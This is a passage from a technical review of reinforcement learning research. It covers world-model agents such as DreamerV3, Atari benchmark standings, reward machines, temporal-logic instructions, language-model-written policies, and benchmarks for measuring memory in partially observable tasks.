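The model trains on stored sequences of 64 steps. It learns to reconstruct each image, predict rewards and episode endings, and make the dynamics predictor's prediction match the encoder's output. The same objective also nudges the encoder towards outputs that are easy to predict.

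The model can then run without the game. Starting from a stored moment, the policy picks an action, $f$ updates the memory, and $p$ supplies the next description in place of the encoder. DreamerV3 does this for 15 steps at a time, about one second of Atari play. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets out, the value network learns from a target that mixes imagined rewards with its own estimates:

$$V_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\,\big(\hat r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big) + \lambda\,\big(\hat r_t + \gamma V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big)$$

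Here $s$ stands for $h$ and $z$ together. If $\lambda$ is 0, the target is the ordinary one-step target. If $\lambda$ is 1, the target adds up every imagined reward and uses the value estimate only at the end of the rollout. $\lambda$ is usually set to 0.95.

On Atari 100k, DreamerV3 makes 25,000 updates, each using 1,024 stored time steps. If one imagined rollout starts from each stored step, the policy trains on about 380 million imagined steps generated from 100,000 real ones.

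The policy also uses $h_t$ when it plays the real game, so the same network serves as both simulator and memory. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe its role under partial observability as inferring a belief-like state from the history.

The Tiger problem shows why learning to predict can produce such a state. If each sound indicates the correct side 85% of the time, the next sound has a 74.5% chance of coming from the left after one sound from the left, and an 83% chance after two. A network can predict these sounds well only if it keeps track of how many it has heard on each side, and that count is all an optimal policy needs. Prediction gives the network a training signal at every step, whereas a recurrent agent like Ni and colleagues' has to learn what to store from the reward.

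The method can fail to learn to remember information that matters only much later. In the T-maze's uniform corridor, remembering the signal doesn't help the model predict the next image. It helps only at the junction, when the model has to predict the reward. If the signal lies more than 64 steps back, no training sequence includes both the signal and the junction, so the model has no direct way to learn the connection. For the warehouse robot, 64 steps is 6.4 seconds.

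DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, an open-world game in which the player gathers materials and crafts tools. To find a diamond, the player must collect wood and then make a series of better pickaxes. The player sees only what is in front of the character. The agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game.

DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. In the 2023 paper, 24 of 40 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and the first came after 29 million. Diamonds remained rare, with 50 successful episodes across all 40 runs. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, every run found one. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, 100 million steps are 58 days of continuous play.

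### Standings in 2026

Scores for the same agent vary a little between papers, because some report new runs and others copy published numbers. The figures in the table come from Schwarzer and colleagues, Peng, Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

| Agent | Approach | IQM | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-SPR (2023) | model-free, resets | 0.631 | 9 |
| BBF (2023) | model-free, larger network | 1.045 | 12 |
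| Chen and colleagues (2026) | model-free, ensemble | 1.070 | 14 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | learned model, search | 1.020 | 14 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | learned model, imagined practice | 0.521 | 10 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | learned model, imagined practice | 0.641 | 11 |
| Simulus (2025) | learned model, imagined practice | 0.913 | 12 |
| EASimulus (2026) | learned model, imagined practice | 1.004 | 12 |

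EASimulus extends Simulus by training its model to predict where the screen will change noticeably, as well as the next observation. This directs learning towards moving objects. Peng, Li and colleagues describe it as the first world-model agent without search to exceed an IQM of 1. On Breakout, its score rose from 153 to 237.

World models do better against model-free agents in continuous control from images. Peng, Li and colleagues report average scores on ten hard tasks, with 500,000 interactions per task and a maximum score of 1,000. The model-free agent DrQ-v2 scored 486, the world-model agent DreamerV3 scored 606, and DreamerV3 with their event prediction scored 724.

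Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, trained a single agent on all 26 games. Its mean normalised score was 1.104, against 1.142 for 26 separate copies of an agent called STORM, and it had half as many weights as those copies combined.

### Practising inside a frozen model

A strong score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has an accurate world model. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained five world-model agents in the usual way, then froze their models. Inside each frozen model, they trained a policy from scratch using that agent's own learning method, and then tested the policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

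| Agent | Original agent in Pong | New policy from frozen model | Games of 26 where the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 |

When an independent policy played inside the models, the ball disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off the paddle. STORM's new policies scored zero in 13 games, and random play scores more in 12 of them. Each result comes from a single training run, so individual scores are uncertain, but a consistent drop across four or five designs is hard to attribute to chance.

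The likely explanation is that normal training keeps correcting the model. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the model, its next real games provide data that helps correct the error. The model therefore only has to be accurate temporarily, in situations close to those the current policy reaches. A new policy reaches situations that were never in the model's training data or that the model no longer predicts well, and nothing corrects the model's errors there.

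Lu, Xia and colleagues tested this by freezing models partway through training while the agents kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER less clearly so, and Simulus was unaffected, so the explanation accounts for only part of the gap. Another cause may be that the ball occupies very few pixels, so a model can predict images well on average even when it gets the ball wrong. Weighting errors around the ball more heavily raised the scores of policies trained in four of the five models by 6 to 12 points. The best of these policies averaged −1.0, still far from 21, and a person had to specify that the ball was important.

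Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, got much better results from fixed models. A single model trained on 100,000 stored steps from each of the 26 games produced policies with a median score of 77%, where 0% is random play and 100% is an expert's performance. But the stored steps came from a procedure built around the expert, which had learned from hundreds of millions of real interactions. The data therefore included examples of good play, which an agent learning from scratch has to discover. In *Neural Fields as World Models* (2026), a policy for catching falling balls succeeded 81.5% of the time after training in a frozen model and 89.0% after training in the true environment, but that task is far simpler than most Atari games.

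The agents' scores come from the real game, so these tests don't reduce them. But a warehouse that had trained a robot this way couldn't assume that it could use the same model to train a policy for a different job without more real driving.

Results for learned models of robots are similarly mixed. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two pretrained robot policies on three tasks, with 120 attempts per combination in a learned model and 120 on the real robot. Success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97, but across only six combinations. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) found that pretrained policies did better after practice in learned models than after ordinary fine-tuning, for example succeeding 71% of the time instead of 55% at adjusting a bottle. Practice in the original simulator worked better still.

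Planning with such a model, without a trained policy, is harder. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a model ranked actions reliably only five to ten steps ahead, on tasks that took 16 to 53 steps. Planning entirely from imagination after the first image rarely succeeded. Observing the real result after each step helped a little, and supplying nearby subgoals from an expert helped most.

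### Do game scores predict the cost on a physical system?

One objection to these results is that Atari games are a poor stand-in for real machines, because an emulator waits while the agent computes. BBF spends 10 hours learning from 111 minutes of play, or about 0.36 seconds per step, while a game step lasts 0.067 seconds. DIAMOND takes about six days per game on a single graphics processor. A robot on a slope or a patient on a drug keeps changing while the agent computes, so a late action is based on old observations.

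The sample count also excludes the experience used to design the agent. Schwarzer and colleagues report BBF's scores over 50 runs for each of 26 games. Those 1,300 runs used 130 million samples, or about 100 days of play, and experiments with variants of the agent used many more. Someone with one robot can't run 1,300 trials to learn whether a design choice such as weight decay helps.

Computation can run alongside the task. A separate process can update the network while the policy keeps acting, and a robot that works by day can train overnight on stored data. Faster methods also help, since 40,000 steps of BBF at two updates per sample took an hour on half a graphics processor. But the policy then improves less often per sample, which loses part of the gain from a high replay ratio.

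BBF's results on 29 unseen games are good evidence that its settings weren't specific to the original 26. The unseen games are still Atari games, though, and the ranking of methods can change even between Atari games. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of learning from stored data, Decision Transformer had a higher normalised score than conservative Q-learning on Asteroids (1.08 against 0.87) but a lower one on Asterix (0.76 against 1.34).

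More direct evidence requires experiments on hardware. In *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), a robot moves a real Atari joystick while a camera watches the game on a screen. The setup adds mechanical delay, camera noise and the need to act in real time but leaves the games unchanged, so researchers can measure how much each addition reduces performance. Some robots have also learned skills in under an hour of real-world practice, usually with help from demonstrations or earlier training.

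Hardware aside, the warehouse order is harder than most of the benchmark because its rewards are so rare. The benchmark's 100,000 samples would cover 33 orders and yield at most 33 rewards. The closest match among the 26 games is probably *Private Eye*, where the player has to search many scenes for distant rewards. The human tester scored 69,571 on it, BBF scored 40.5, and random play scores 25.

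## Representing structured tasks, 2018 to 2026

BBF and DreamerV3 learn far more from each sample than DQN, but they represent every task the same way, with large networks that turn what the agent has seen into values and actions. Nothing in these networks corresponds to a box, a stage or a rule, which causes two problems in tasks that have them.

A robot can need new samples for new combinations of familiar elements. If warehouse orders vary by shelf (12), box size (4) and dispatch door (5), there are 240 kinds of order. A robot that learned about shelves, boxes and doors separately would have 21 things to learn, while a network that learns whole orders may need examples of many of the 240, depending on how well it generalises.

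The reward may also depend on an earlier event, such as the scan that must come before packing, so the reward isn't Markov. A recurrent network could be trained to store a record of the scan, but it would have to learn from a very rare reward that scanning matters.

Since 2018, researchers have tried to build the missing structure into the agent's perception, skills, reward and instructions. In 2026, one group had a language model write the whole policy as a program.

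### Attention over objects

Around 2001, relational reinforcement learning could apply one rule to any number of blocks, but only because a person had described the blocks as logical facts. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) instead used a network to find the objects and relations in an image.

Their main test was a puzzle called Box-World, set in a room of 12 by 12 pixels that contains coloured keys and locked boxes. A key opens a lock of the same colour and works only once. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem, which the agent has to collect. Opening certain boxes makes the puzzle unsolvable, so the agent has to work out the right sequence of boxes before it uses a key.

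The agent processes each image in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of feature vectors, and the program adds each cell's coordinates. Every cell then counts as an entity, whether or not it contains an object.
2. An attention layer compares every entity with every other one. It uses the same queries, keys and values as a transformer, but it looks across places in one image instead of past steps.
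3. The program repeats the attention step, which lets information travel along a chain from a key to a lock and on to the key inside the box.
4. The program keeps the largest value of each feature across the grid, and a small network turns these into action probabilities and a value estimate.

The attention layer uses the same weights for every pair of entities, so what it learns about a key and a lock in one corner also applies in another. It can also handle more objects without retraining. Suppose the query from a red key scores 4 against the red lock and 0 against nine other entities. The lock then gets an attention weight of $e^4/(e^4+9) \approx 0.86$. With 19 such entities, its weight is still 0.74.

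Zambaldi and colleagues trained the agent on puzzles that needed one to four boxes, then tested it on harder ones with no further training. The control agent used extra convolutional layers instead of attention.

| Puzzles | Solved with attention | Solved by control agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles, 1 to 4 boxes | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
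| Key and lock pairs seen only on dead ends in training | 97% | 13% |

The control agent solved most of the training puzzles but almost none of the longer ones, as one would expect if the network had learned whole puzzles. In the agent with attention, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open, even when the team replaced the colours with arbitrary codes, so the network wasn't just matching colours.

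The advantage was much smaller in a game that wasn't built around relations. On seven mini-games from the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent with attention beat a grandmaster's score in four. But the control agent's scores were close in most games (295 against 303 in one) and slightly higher in another. Attention clearly helped in only one game, where the agent with attention scored 736 and the control agent 602.

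Box-World also leaves out the other two obstacles. The agent sees the whole room, and the key it is holding appears in a corner of the image, so it needs no memory. In StarCraft II, Zambaldi and colleagues had to add a recurrent layer because the agent otherwise tended to choose a path it had already taken. Rare rewards were still a problem in Box-World. A random policy solves 2.3% of one-box puzzles and practically no four-box puzzles, so the training mix had to include easy puzzles for the agent to find any reward.

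Graph networks use a similar calculation but pass information only along connections that a designer has specified. The 2018 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes NerveNet, which treats a simulated robot's body as a graph. The network passes information between connected parts and chooses an action for each one. This suits a body whose joints are known in advance, but in a warehouse the relations that matter change as the robot moves, and the agent would first have to detect them.

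### Learned skills, and why they collapse

Options divide a task over time. The hallway options of 1999 were written by hand, but option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns options from reward. A top-level policy picks an option, the option's own policy picks actions, and a termination function gives the probability at each step that the option ends. Training adjusts all three to increase the return.

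*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways that learning options can fail. Options may shrink until each lasts a single action, or one option may grow until it covers the whole task. In both cases the hierarchy disappears, leaving the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The objective does nothing to prevent this. As *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains, single actions are enough to solve any MDP optimally, so maximising return gives the agent no reason to keep longer skills. The training rule for termination even pushes against them. It compares the current option with the best available one:

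$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - \max_{o'} Q(s,o')$$

An option's advantage is zero for the best option and negative for all others, so training can only raise the probability of stopping. One remedy is a deliberation cost, a margin by which another option must be better before the agent switches. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains the stopping rule on a separate objective that favours options ending in predictable places, and reports that this kept the options from all becoming the same policy.

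Option-critic's best-known result is that agents with more options learn to cross the four-room grid faster. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) tested whether longer-lasting options were the reason by forcing every option to stop after one step. In a version where each step gave a reward of −1, the ordinary agent needed 963 steps on average with one option and 117 with eight. The agent with one-step options needed 963 and 123, so the benefit of extra options had almost nothing to do with how long they lasted.

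Liu and Jing traced it to a flaw in how each option learns. The standard settings multiply an action's apparent advantage by 250 before turning it into a probability. If four actions start out equally likely and one looks better by just 0.032, its probability jumps to about 99.9%. The option then hardly ever tries the other actions, and the update for the chosen one shrinks to almost zero. In about three-fifths of the grid's squares, a typical option was stuck on an action that no optimal policy would choose.

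Extra options give the agent alternatives when one gets stuck. The chance that every option was stuck in a given square fell from 59% with one option to 4% with more. Liu and Jing then made 10% of the actions inside options random during the second half of training. The table gives each agent's average number of steps to the goal, tested without these random actions, in the original task, where the only reward comes at the goal.

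| Options | Standard training | Random actions in second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 56 | 60 |

A single option with enough exploration did as well as eight without it. A score that rises with the number of options is therefore poor evidence that an agent has discovered the stages of a task. The evidence is strong for option-critic on this grid, which was small enough for Liu and Jing to compute the best actions exactly. They also tried neural versions on the same floor plan but didn't test a larger task, so the result doesn't show that learned skills are useless in general.

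### Reward machines

With reward machines, a person specifies the stages of a task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first published the idea in 2018 and gave a fuller account in *Reward Machines* (2020). They point out that somebody has to program the reward function anyway. Standard agents treat this function as a black box and have to discover by trial what the programmer already knew.

A reward machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. Its simplest form is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$, where $U$ is the set of machine states, $u_0$ is the starting state and $F$ is the set of end states. $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state after an event, and $\delta_r$ gives the reward. A separate labelling function detects the events in the environment.

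In the standard example, an agent on a grid has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine needs two states besides its end states:

| Machine state | Agent reaches coffee | Agent reaches office | Agent steps on decoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, no coffee yet | go to $u_1$, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | end, reward 0 |
| $u_1$, has coffee | stay, reward 0 | end, reward 1 | end, reward 0 |

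The machine state provides the one bit of memory that the task requires. Together, the agent's position and the machine state determine whether reaching the office earns a reward, which position alone does not. The agent therefore learns values $Q(s,u,a)$ for the pair, and the problem is an MDP again.

The agent also knows the machine's rules, so it can calculate what any step would have earned in every machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$, it makes one update for every machine state $u$:

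$$Q(s,u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,u,a) + \eta\,\big[r_u + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',u',a') - Q(s,u,a)\big]$$

Here $r_u$ and $u'$ are the reward and next machine state that the rules give for a start in $u$.

Suppose all values start at 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the agent enters the office without coffee. The update for $u_0$ has a reward of 0 and changes nothing. The update for $u_1$ has a reward of 1 and ends the task, so the value of that step rises from 0 to 0.5. The agent has begun to learn how to get to the office with coffee, even though it has never held any. An ordinary learner would record only that entering the office earned no reward.

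The agent moves across the grid in the same way with or without coffee, so the calculated samples used for the extra updates follow the true probabilities. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that the method converges to an optimal policy when it stores values in a table. A warehouse order with five stages would give five updates per sample, and a robot that passed the dispatch door with nothing to deliver would still learn something about reaching it.

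A second method, HRM, treats each arrow in the machine as an option, such as "get from $u_0$ to $u_1$", and learns all the options at once. It often learned faster at first but settled on worse policies, because each option finishes its own stage as quickly as possible. On the grid, it goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another is on the way to the office.

CRM and HRM both beat ordinary learning on the same combined state in every experiment. The gap was largest on a grid of ten crafting tasks modelled on Minecraft, where ordinary Q-learning made almost no progress. With continuous actions, the better method depended on the task. When a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points, CRM completed about nine laps and HRM about six, because HRM's robot ran past each point at full speed before turning. When the robot had to run through a series of markers to a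 distant point, HRM was clearly better and CRM was unreliable. Early in training the robot never gets near the last marker, so none of its steps would earn the reward in any machine state, and CRM gains little by recalculating them.

The extra updates take more computation, though they can run in parallel. A finite-state machine can also count only up to a fixed number, so it can't express a rule such as "return as many boxes as you took" unless the number of boxes is limited.

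The more serious requirement is reliable event detection. Suppose the warehouse robot's detector falsely reports a scan once in 10,000 steps, and the robot needs 1,000 steps to find the item. The machine then has about a 10% chance of moving on too early. Its state stays wrong for the rest of the order, and in training the robot would earn a reward for delivering an item it never scanned. Unlike a belief state, the machine's state holds no probabilities, so it can't represent doubt about whether the scan took place.

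### Learning the machine from experience

The reward machine for the coffee task serves as a memory, and a person designed it. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent could find a suitable machine by itself when part of the state is hidden.

In one example, three rooms open off a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. An agent without memory can't know whether it has pressed the button or which room it has already checked. A state machine can track this with four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. If the cookie's room is unknown and the agent finds the green room empty, the machine moves to the state for a cookie in the blue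 room.

Toro Icarte and colleagues looked for the machine that best predicts the next events from its current state. They collected sequences of events from the agent's exploration and used a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a candidate and keeps the improvements. The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards would not have helped the agent, because it has one state and gives a reward of 1 for eating a cookie, which is correct but provides no memory. Searching for the machine that leads to the best policy would work, but each candidate would need its own training run.

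The resulting agents clearly outperformed three deep reinforcement learning agents with recurrent memories on three partially observable tasks. The machine is also much easier to inspect than an LSTM, since a person can read what each state stands for. But the method needs hand-made event detectors, which determine what the machine can store. The search also favours states that help with prediction, whether or not they affect the reward.

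Reusing samples also becomes riskier. In the cookie task, the agent can't find a cookie in the state "no cookie", so it would learn from an impossible event if it updated that state's values with a sample in which it found one. Toro Icarte and colleagues could only partly correct for this.

### Instructions in temporal logic

A reward machine describes one task at a time, whereas a useful robot should follow instructions it has never received before. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, trained agents on instructions in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. LTL adds operators such as "eventually" ($\Diamond$), "always" ($\Box$) and "until" ($\mathsf{U}$) to ordinary logic. A shortened warehouse order could be

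$$\Diamond\big(\text{scan} \wedge \Diamond(\text{pack} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{deliver})\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\neg\text{pack} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{scan}\big)$$

The first part requires scanning, packing and delivering in that order, and the second forbids packing before the scan.

After every step, the program rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done, a procedure called progression. Once the robot scans the item, the second part is satisfied and disappears, and the first becomes $\Diamond(\text{pack} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{deliver})$. After the robot packs the item, only $\Diamond\,\text{deliver}$ is left. If the robot packs the item before scanning it, the formula becomes false and the episode ends with a reward of −1. Completing the formula earns a reward of 1.

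The policy receives the current observation and the remaining formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that if the agent can see the environment's state, the best policy of this kind earns as much reward as the best policy that sees the whole history.

Many earlier systems gave the agent only the next subgoal. Vaezipoor and colleagues showed how this can fail, using an example with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms have a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. An agent told only to "go to blue" doesn't know which colour comes next, so it picks the wrong room half the time. An agent that receives the whole formula can pick the right room.

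To encode a formula, the program turns it into a tree, with operators above the parts they apply to, and a graph network passes information up to the root. The team pretrained this network in an imaginary environment with no physics, where each action makes one event happen, so the network could learn what the formulas mean before the agent took any steps in the real task.

The main test used a 7 by 7 grid with 12 letters, where the agent had to visit letters in certain orders or avoid some of them. There were over $10^{39}$ possible ordering tasks, so nearly every test instruction was new. The team also tested sequences longer than any in training. The table shows average total reward, where 1 means the agent completed every instruction.

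| Agent | Avoidance, as in training | Avoidance, twice as deep | Ordering, as in training | Ordering, three times as deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression, pretrained graph network | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Progression, GRU encoder | 0.89 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Next useful events only | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GRU without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The last agent had to remember which parts of the instruction it had finished, and it did badly even on tasks like those in training. Progression tracked the finished parts exactly. The graph network mattered most on long instructions, probably because it handles each part of a formula the same way wherever the part occurs. It had more trouble with added parallel parts, and its reward fell to 0.64 on avoidance tasks with three of them instead of the two in training.

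Later papers differ on how much of the formula the agent should see. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) argues that encoding the whole formula makes it harder for LTL2Action to adapt to unfamiliar formulas, and handles subgoals one by one instead. Handling them separately could bring back the problem of the locking doors. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) keeps the full sequence but represents each step as a logical condition, so an agent that has learned to achieve *a* and *b* separately can also achieve both at once. A 2026 version with the same title adds an environment that penalizes short-sightedness, in which entering a purple zone makes all the green zones disappear.

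All these methods depend on event detectors. Vaezipoor and colleagues assumed an error-free detector and left open whether an agent could learn one and cope with its errors. Formulas and reward machines, however, have become easier to obtain. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data, to generate reward machines automatically.

### Policies written as code

A language model that can write a reward machine might also write the policy. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the source code of an environment, including its rules and rewards, and wrote a program that chose the actions. It could run the program, examine its failures and revise it, using up to 1,600 episodes per task. The finished program ran without the language model and received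 the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents it was compared with.

The 16 online tasks came from four families: StarCraft battles, simple multi-agent coordination games, grid puzzles, and simulated landers and walkers. The programs beat the model-free baseline on 15 of them. The exception was a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, where the programs won 85% of games and the baseline won 95%.

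In DoorKey, one of the grid puzzles, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it receives a reward only at the end. The table shows how many environment steps each method needed to reach a set target, which was 80% success on the grid puzzles.

| Task | Model-free agent | DreamerV3 | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | not within 10 million | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Four rooms | not within 10 million | 3.1 million | 3,651 |
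| Memory | not within 10 million | not within 10 million | 1,221 |
| Lunar Lander, no wind | 2.1 million | 1.1 million | 20,316 |
| Bipedal Walker | 633,000 | 2.2 million | 530,000 |

The count for the programs includes 100 validation episodes. In DoorKey that leaves at most about 18 steps per episode, so Codex must have written a working program with very little trial and error. DreamerV3's figure is approximate because the team tested it only every 100,000 steps, but this can't explain a more than 200-fold gap.

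Programs can represent stages and memory as ordinary variables. For the Memory puzzle, the program stores an object that the agent sees early and must recognise later. For the four rooms, it draws a map as the agent explores. The source code specifies that each wall has one opening, so once the agent finds it, the program can fill in the rest of the wall without the agent seeing it. Removing the intermediate rewards hardly affected the programs on most tasks, while the StarCraft baseline trained without them won no battles on any of the four maps.

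The programs did much worse at precise continuous control. In separate tests, Codex wrote policies from recorded data without being able to try them out. On nine simulated running and hopping tasks, the programs averaged 59.9 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 80.6 for conservative Q-learning. On six tasks with a simulated human-like hand, they averaged 17.4, half the score of a network that copied the recorded actions. DreamerV3 also beat the programs on both online walking tasks.

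A program can match recorded actions well and still control a robot badly. One program for a two-legged walker predicted the recorded actions slightly worse than a simpler version overall, but better in the stretches that led to high rewards. With this program in control, the walker finished behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes. This result doesn't establish why the program failed.

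### What remains without the source code

A real warehouse has no source code, so Zhang and colleagues repeated all 16 online tasks with only the task descriptions and the interface documentation. Codex could still test its programs, which again had a higher average score than the model-free baseline on 15 of the 16 tasks. Scores were higher with the source code on eight tasks, the same on five and slightly lower on three.

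| Task family | Model-free agent | Program without source | Program with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles, win rate | 43% | 92% | 96% |
| Grid puzzles, success rate | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Landers and walkers, average return | 122 | 195 | 212 |

Zhang and colleagues report scores but not step counts for these runs, so their results don't show whether DoorKey still takes so few steps. But episodes in the coordination games last at most 25 steps, so 1,600 of them take at most 40,000 steps, while the model-free agent needed at least 2.5 million to reach the target.

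The source mattered much more when Codex could not try out its programs. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete four tasks such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, Codex had only recorded data. When the recordings seldom showed all four tasks, programs written with the source completed all four in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for programs written without it. The source specifies when each task counts as complete, which let Codex sort the recordings by task. The 3% figure is more relevant to machines that are too dangerous or expensive to experiment on.

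Another weakness of the runs without source is that GPT-6 Astra may have learned about the games in training. All the benchmarks are public, and code and discussions of most of them have been online for years. Withholding the files from Codex doesn't remove anything learned that way, so the comparison can't separate what the model worked out by testing from what it learned in training. A fairer test would use unpublished environments written after the model was trained.

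Zhang and colleagues tested changed versions of the tasks, with mixed results. When they reduced the agent's view in the grid puzzles from 7 by 7 squares to 5 by 5, the old programs almost always failed. After Codex revised them once, without running them, they succeeded in at least 98% of episodes. In StarCraft, the marine program won 94% of battles with ten marines against eleven after one revision, but none with 27 against 30.

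A coding agent also costs little compared with training on real equipment. The average cost per task with source access ranged from under $1 for the grid puzzles to $26 for the coordination games, whereas 1,600 warehouse orders would take more than 133 hours of driving. However, the programs in these tests received structured inputs, such as the type of object in each square or the position and health of each soldier. The warehouse robot has a camera, and it would need a trained network to recognise the right item before any program could decide what to do with it.

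## Testing what memory contributes, 2025 to 2026

Codex's program for the Memory puzzle kept the object it had seen in an ordinary variable, whereas a trained agent has to learn what to store. In 2022, well-tuned recurrent agents matched most specialised memory methods, which suggested that poor results on partially observable tasks often had causes other than the memory module, even though it is the obvious thing to blame. In 2025 and 2026, several groups designed experiments to find out how much of an agent's score depends on its memory.

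### Tasks where more information does not help

Before testing an agent's memory on a task, researchers can check whether memory could improve performance on it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that are as similar as possible except in how much of the hidden state they receive. If the better-informed agent scores clearly higher, the paper calls the task memory improvable, because an agent that remembered the missing information could close the gap. If it doesn't, a higher score on the task is poor evidence of a better memory.

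Their example is the board game Battleship, in which the agent fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. The game can give the agent three levels of information:

- whether the last shot hit, and nothing else
- a grid that marks every earlier hit and miss
- the same grid with the ships' positions added

An agent with a memory module plays at the lowest level and has to remember where it has fired. Its fair ceiling is the performance of an agent that receives the grid of hits and misses, since that grid contains everything useful in the history. The memory agent can't be expected to match an agent that sees the ships, because memory can't reveal a ship that hasn't been hit.

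The test disqualified several popular tasks that hide a simulated robot's positions or velocities, as eight of the 21 tasks in the 2022 comparison did. Tao and colleagues trained each agent 30 times and found that, more often than not, a recurrent agent with incomplete input beat a memoryless agent with complete input. This happened when a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker received only positions. Memory can't explain this advantage because the memoryless agent was missing no information, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, perhaps by being easier to train or able to represent better policies. Part of the recurrent agent's success in 2022 may therefore have had little to do with memory.

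Ordinary training settings can be similarly misleading. On the walker with hidden positions, scores rose as Tao and colleagues widened the network from 32 to 64 to 256 units. In a maze, training on 256 parallel copies of the task generally worked better than training on 64, with the same total number of samples. A researcher who tests a new memory module with a wider network than the baseline could easily credit the module with the gain.

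Tao and colleagues gathered the tasks that passed the test into a benchmark called POBAX. It includes Battleship, mazes, robots seen through a camera, and a survival game with the player's inventory cropped out of the picture. They tried two recurrent agents and a transformer. On every task, all three scored between the memoryless agent and the better-informed one, as expected if the tasks measure memory. They left out a third maze because none of the agents could cope with its rare rewards, which is a problem of exploration.

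A performance gap between two agents can still have more than one cause. If the better-informed agent receives numbers and the other receives pixels, part of the gap comes from the second agent having to learn to interpret images.

### Paired games and misplaced credit

POPGym Arcade avoids this problem. It is the successor to POPGym, the collection of small memory tests on which S5 outscored the GRU, and consists of ten Atari-style games, each in two versions with the same rules, actions and image size. One version shows everything the player needs, and the other hides some of it, for example by making the ball in Breakout disappear.

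Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, use these pairs to split an agent's score into parts. Let $J$ be the average return, with a subscript for whether the agent has a memory module and a superscript for the version of the game:

$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{mem}}^{\text{full}} - J_{\text{mem}}^{\text{partial}}, \qquad \text{bias} = J_{\text{mem}}^{\text{full}} - J_{\text{none}}^{\text{full}}$$

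The observability gap is what the agent loses by having to infer the hidden information. The memory bias is what it gains or loses by having a memory module in a game that doesn't require one. Rearranging the two definitions gives

$$J_{\text{mem}}^{\text{partial}} = J_{\text{none}}^{\text{full}} + \text{bias} - \text{gap}$$

Most papers report only the score on the left, and very different agents can get the same score. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent memory with linear updates, scored 0.469 on the partially observable games, where 1 is the maximum. MinGRU, a simplified GRU, scored 0.471. But Gated DeltaNet's gap was 0.090 smaller, and its bias was 0.091 more negative. It recovered hidden information better but lost the whole advantage through side effects of having the memory module.

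In tests on Battleship and Minesweeper, enlarging the recurrent state tended to shrink the gap, while adding recurrent layers eventually worsened the bias. An agent with a large gap therefore probably needs a bigger memory, while an agent with a strongly negative bias probably needs a simpler one.

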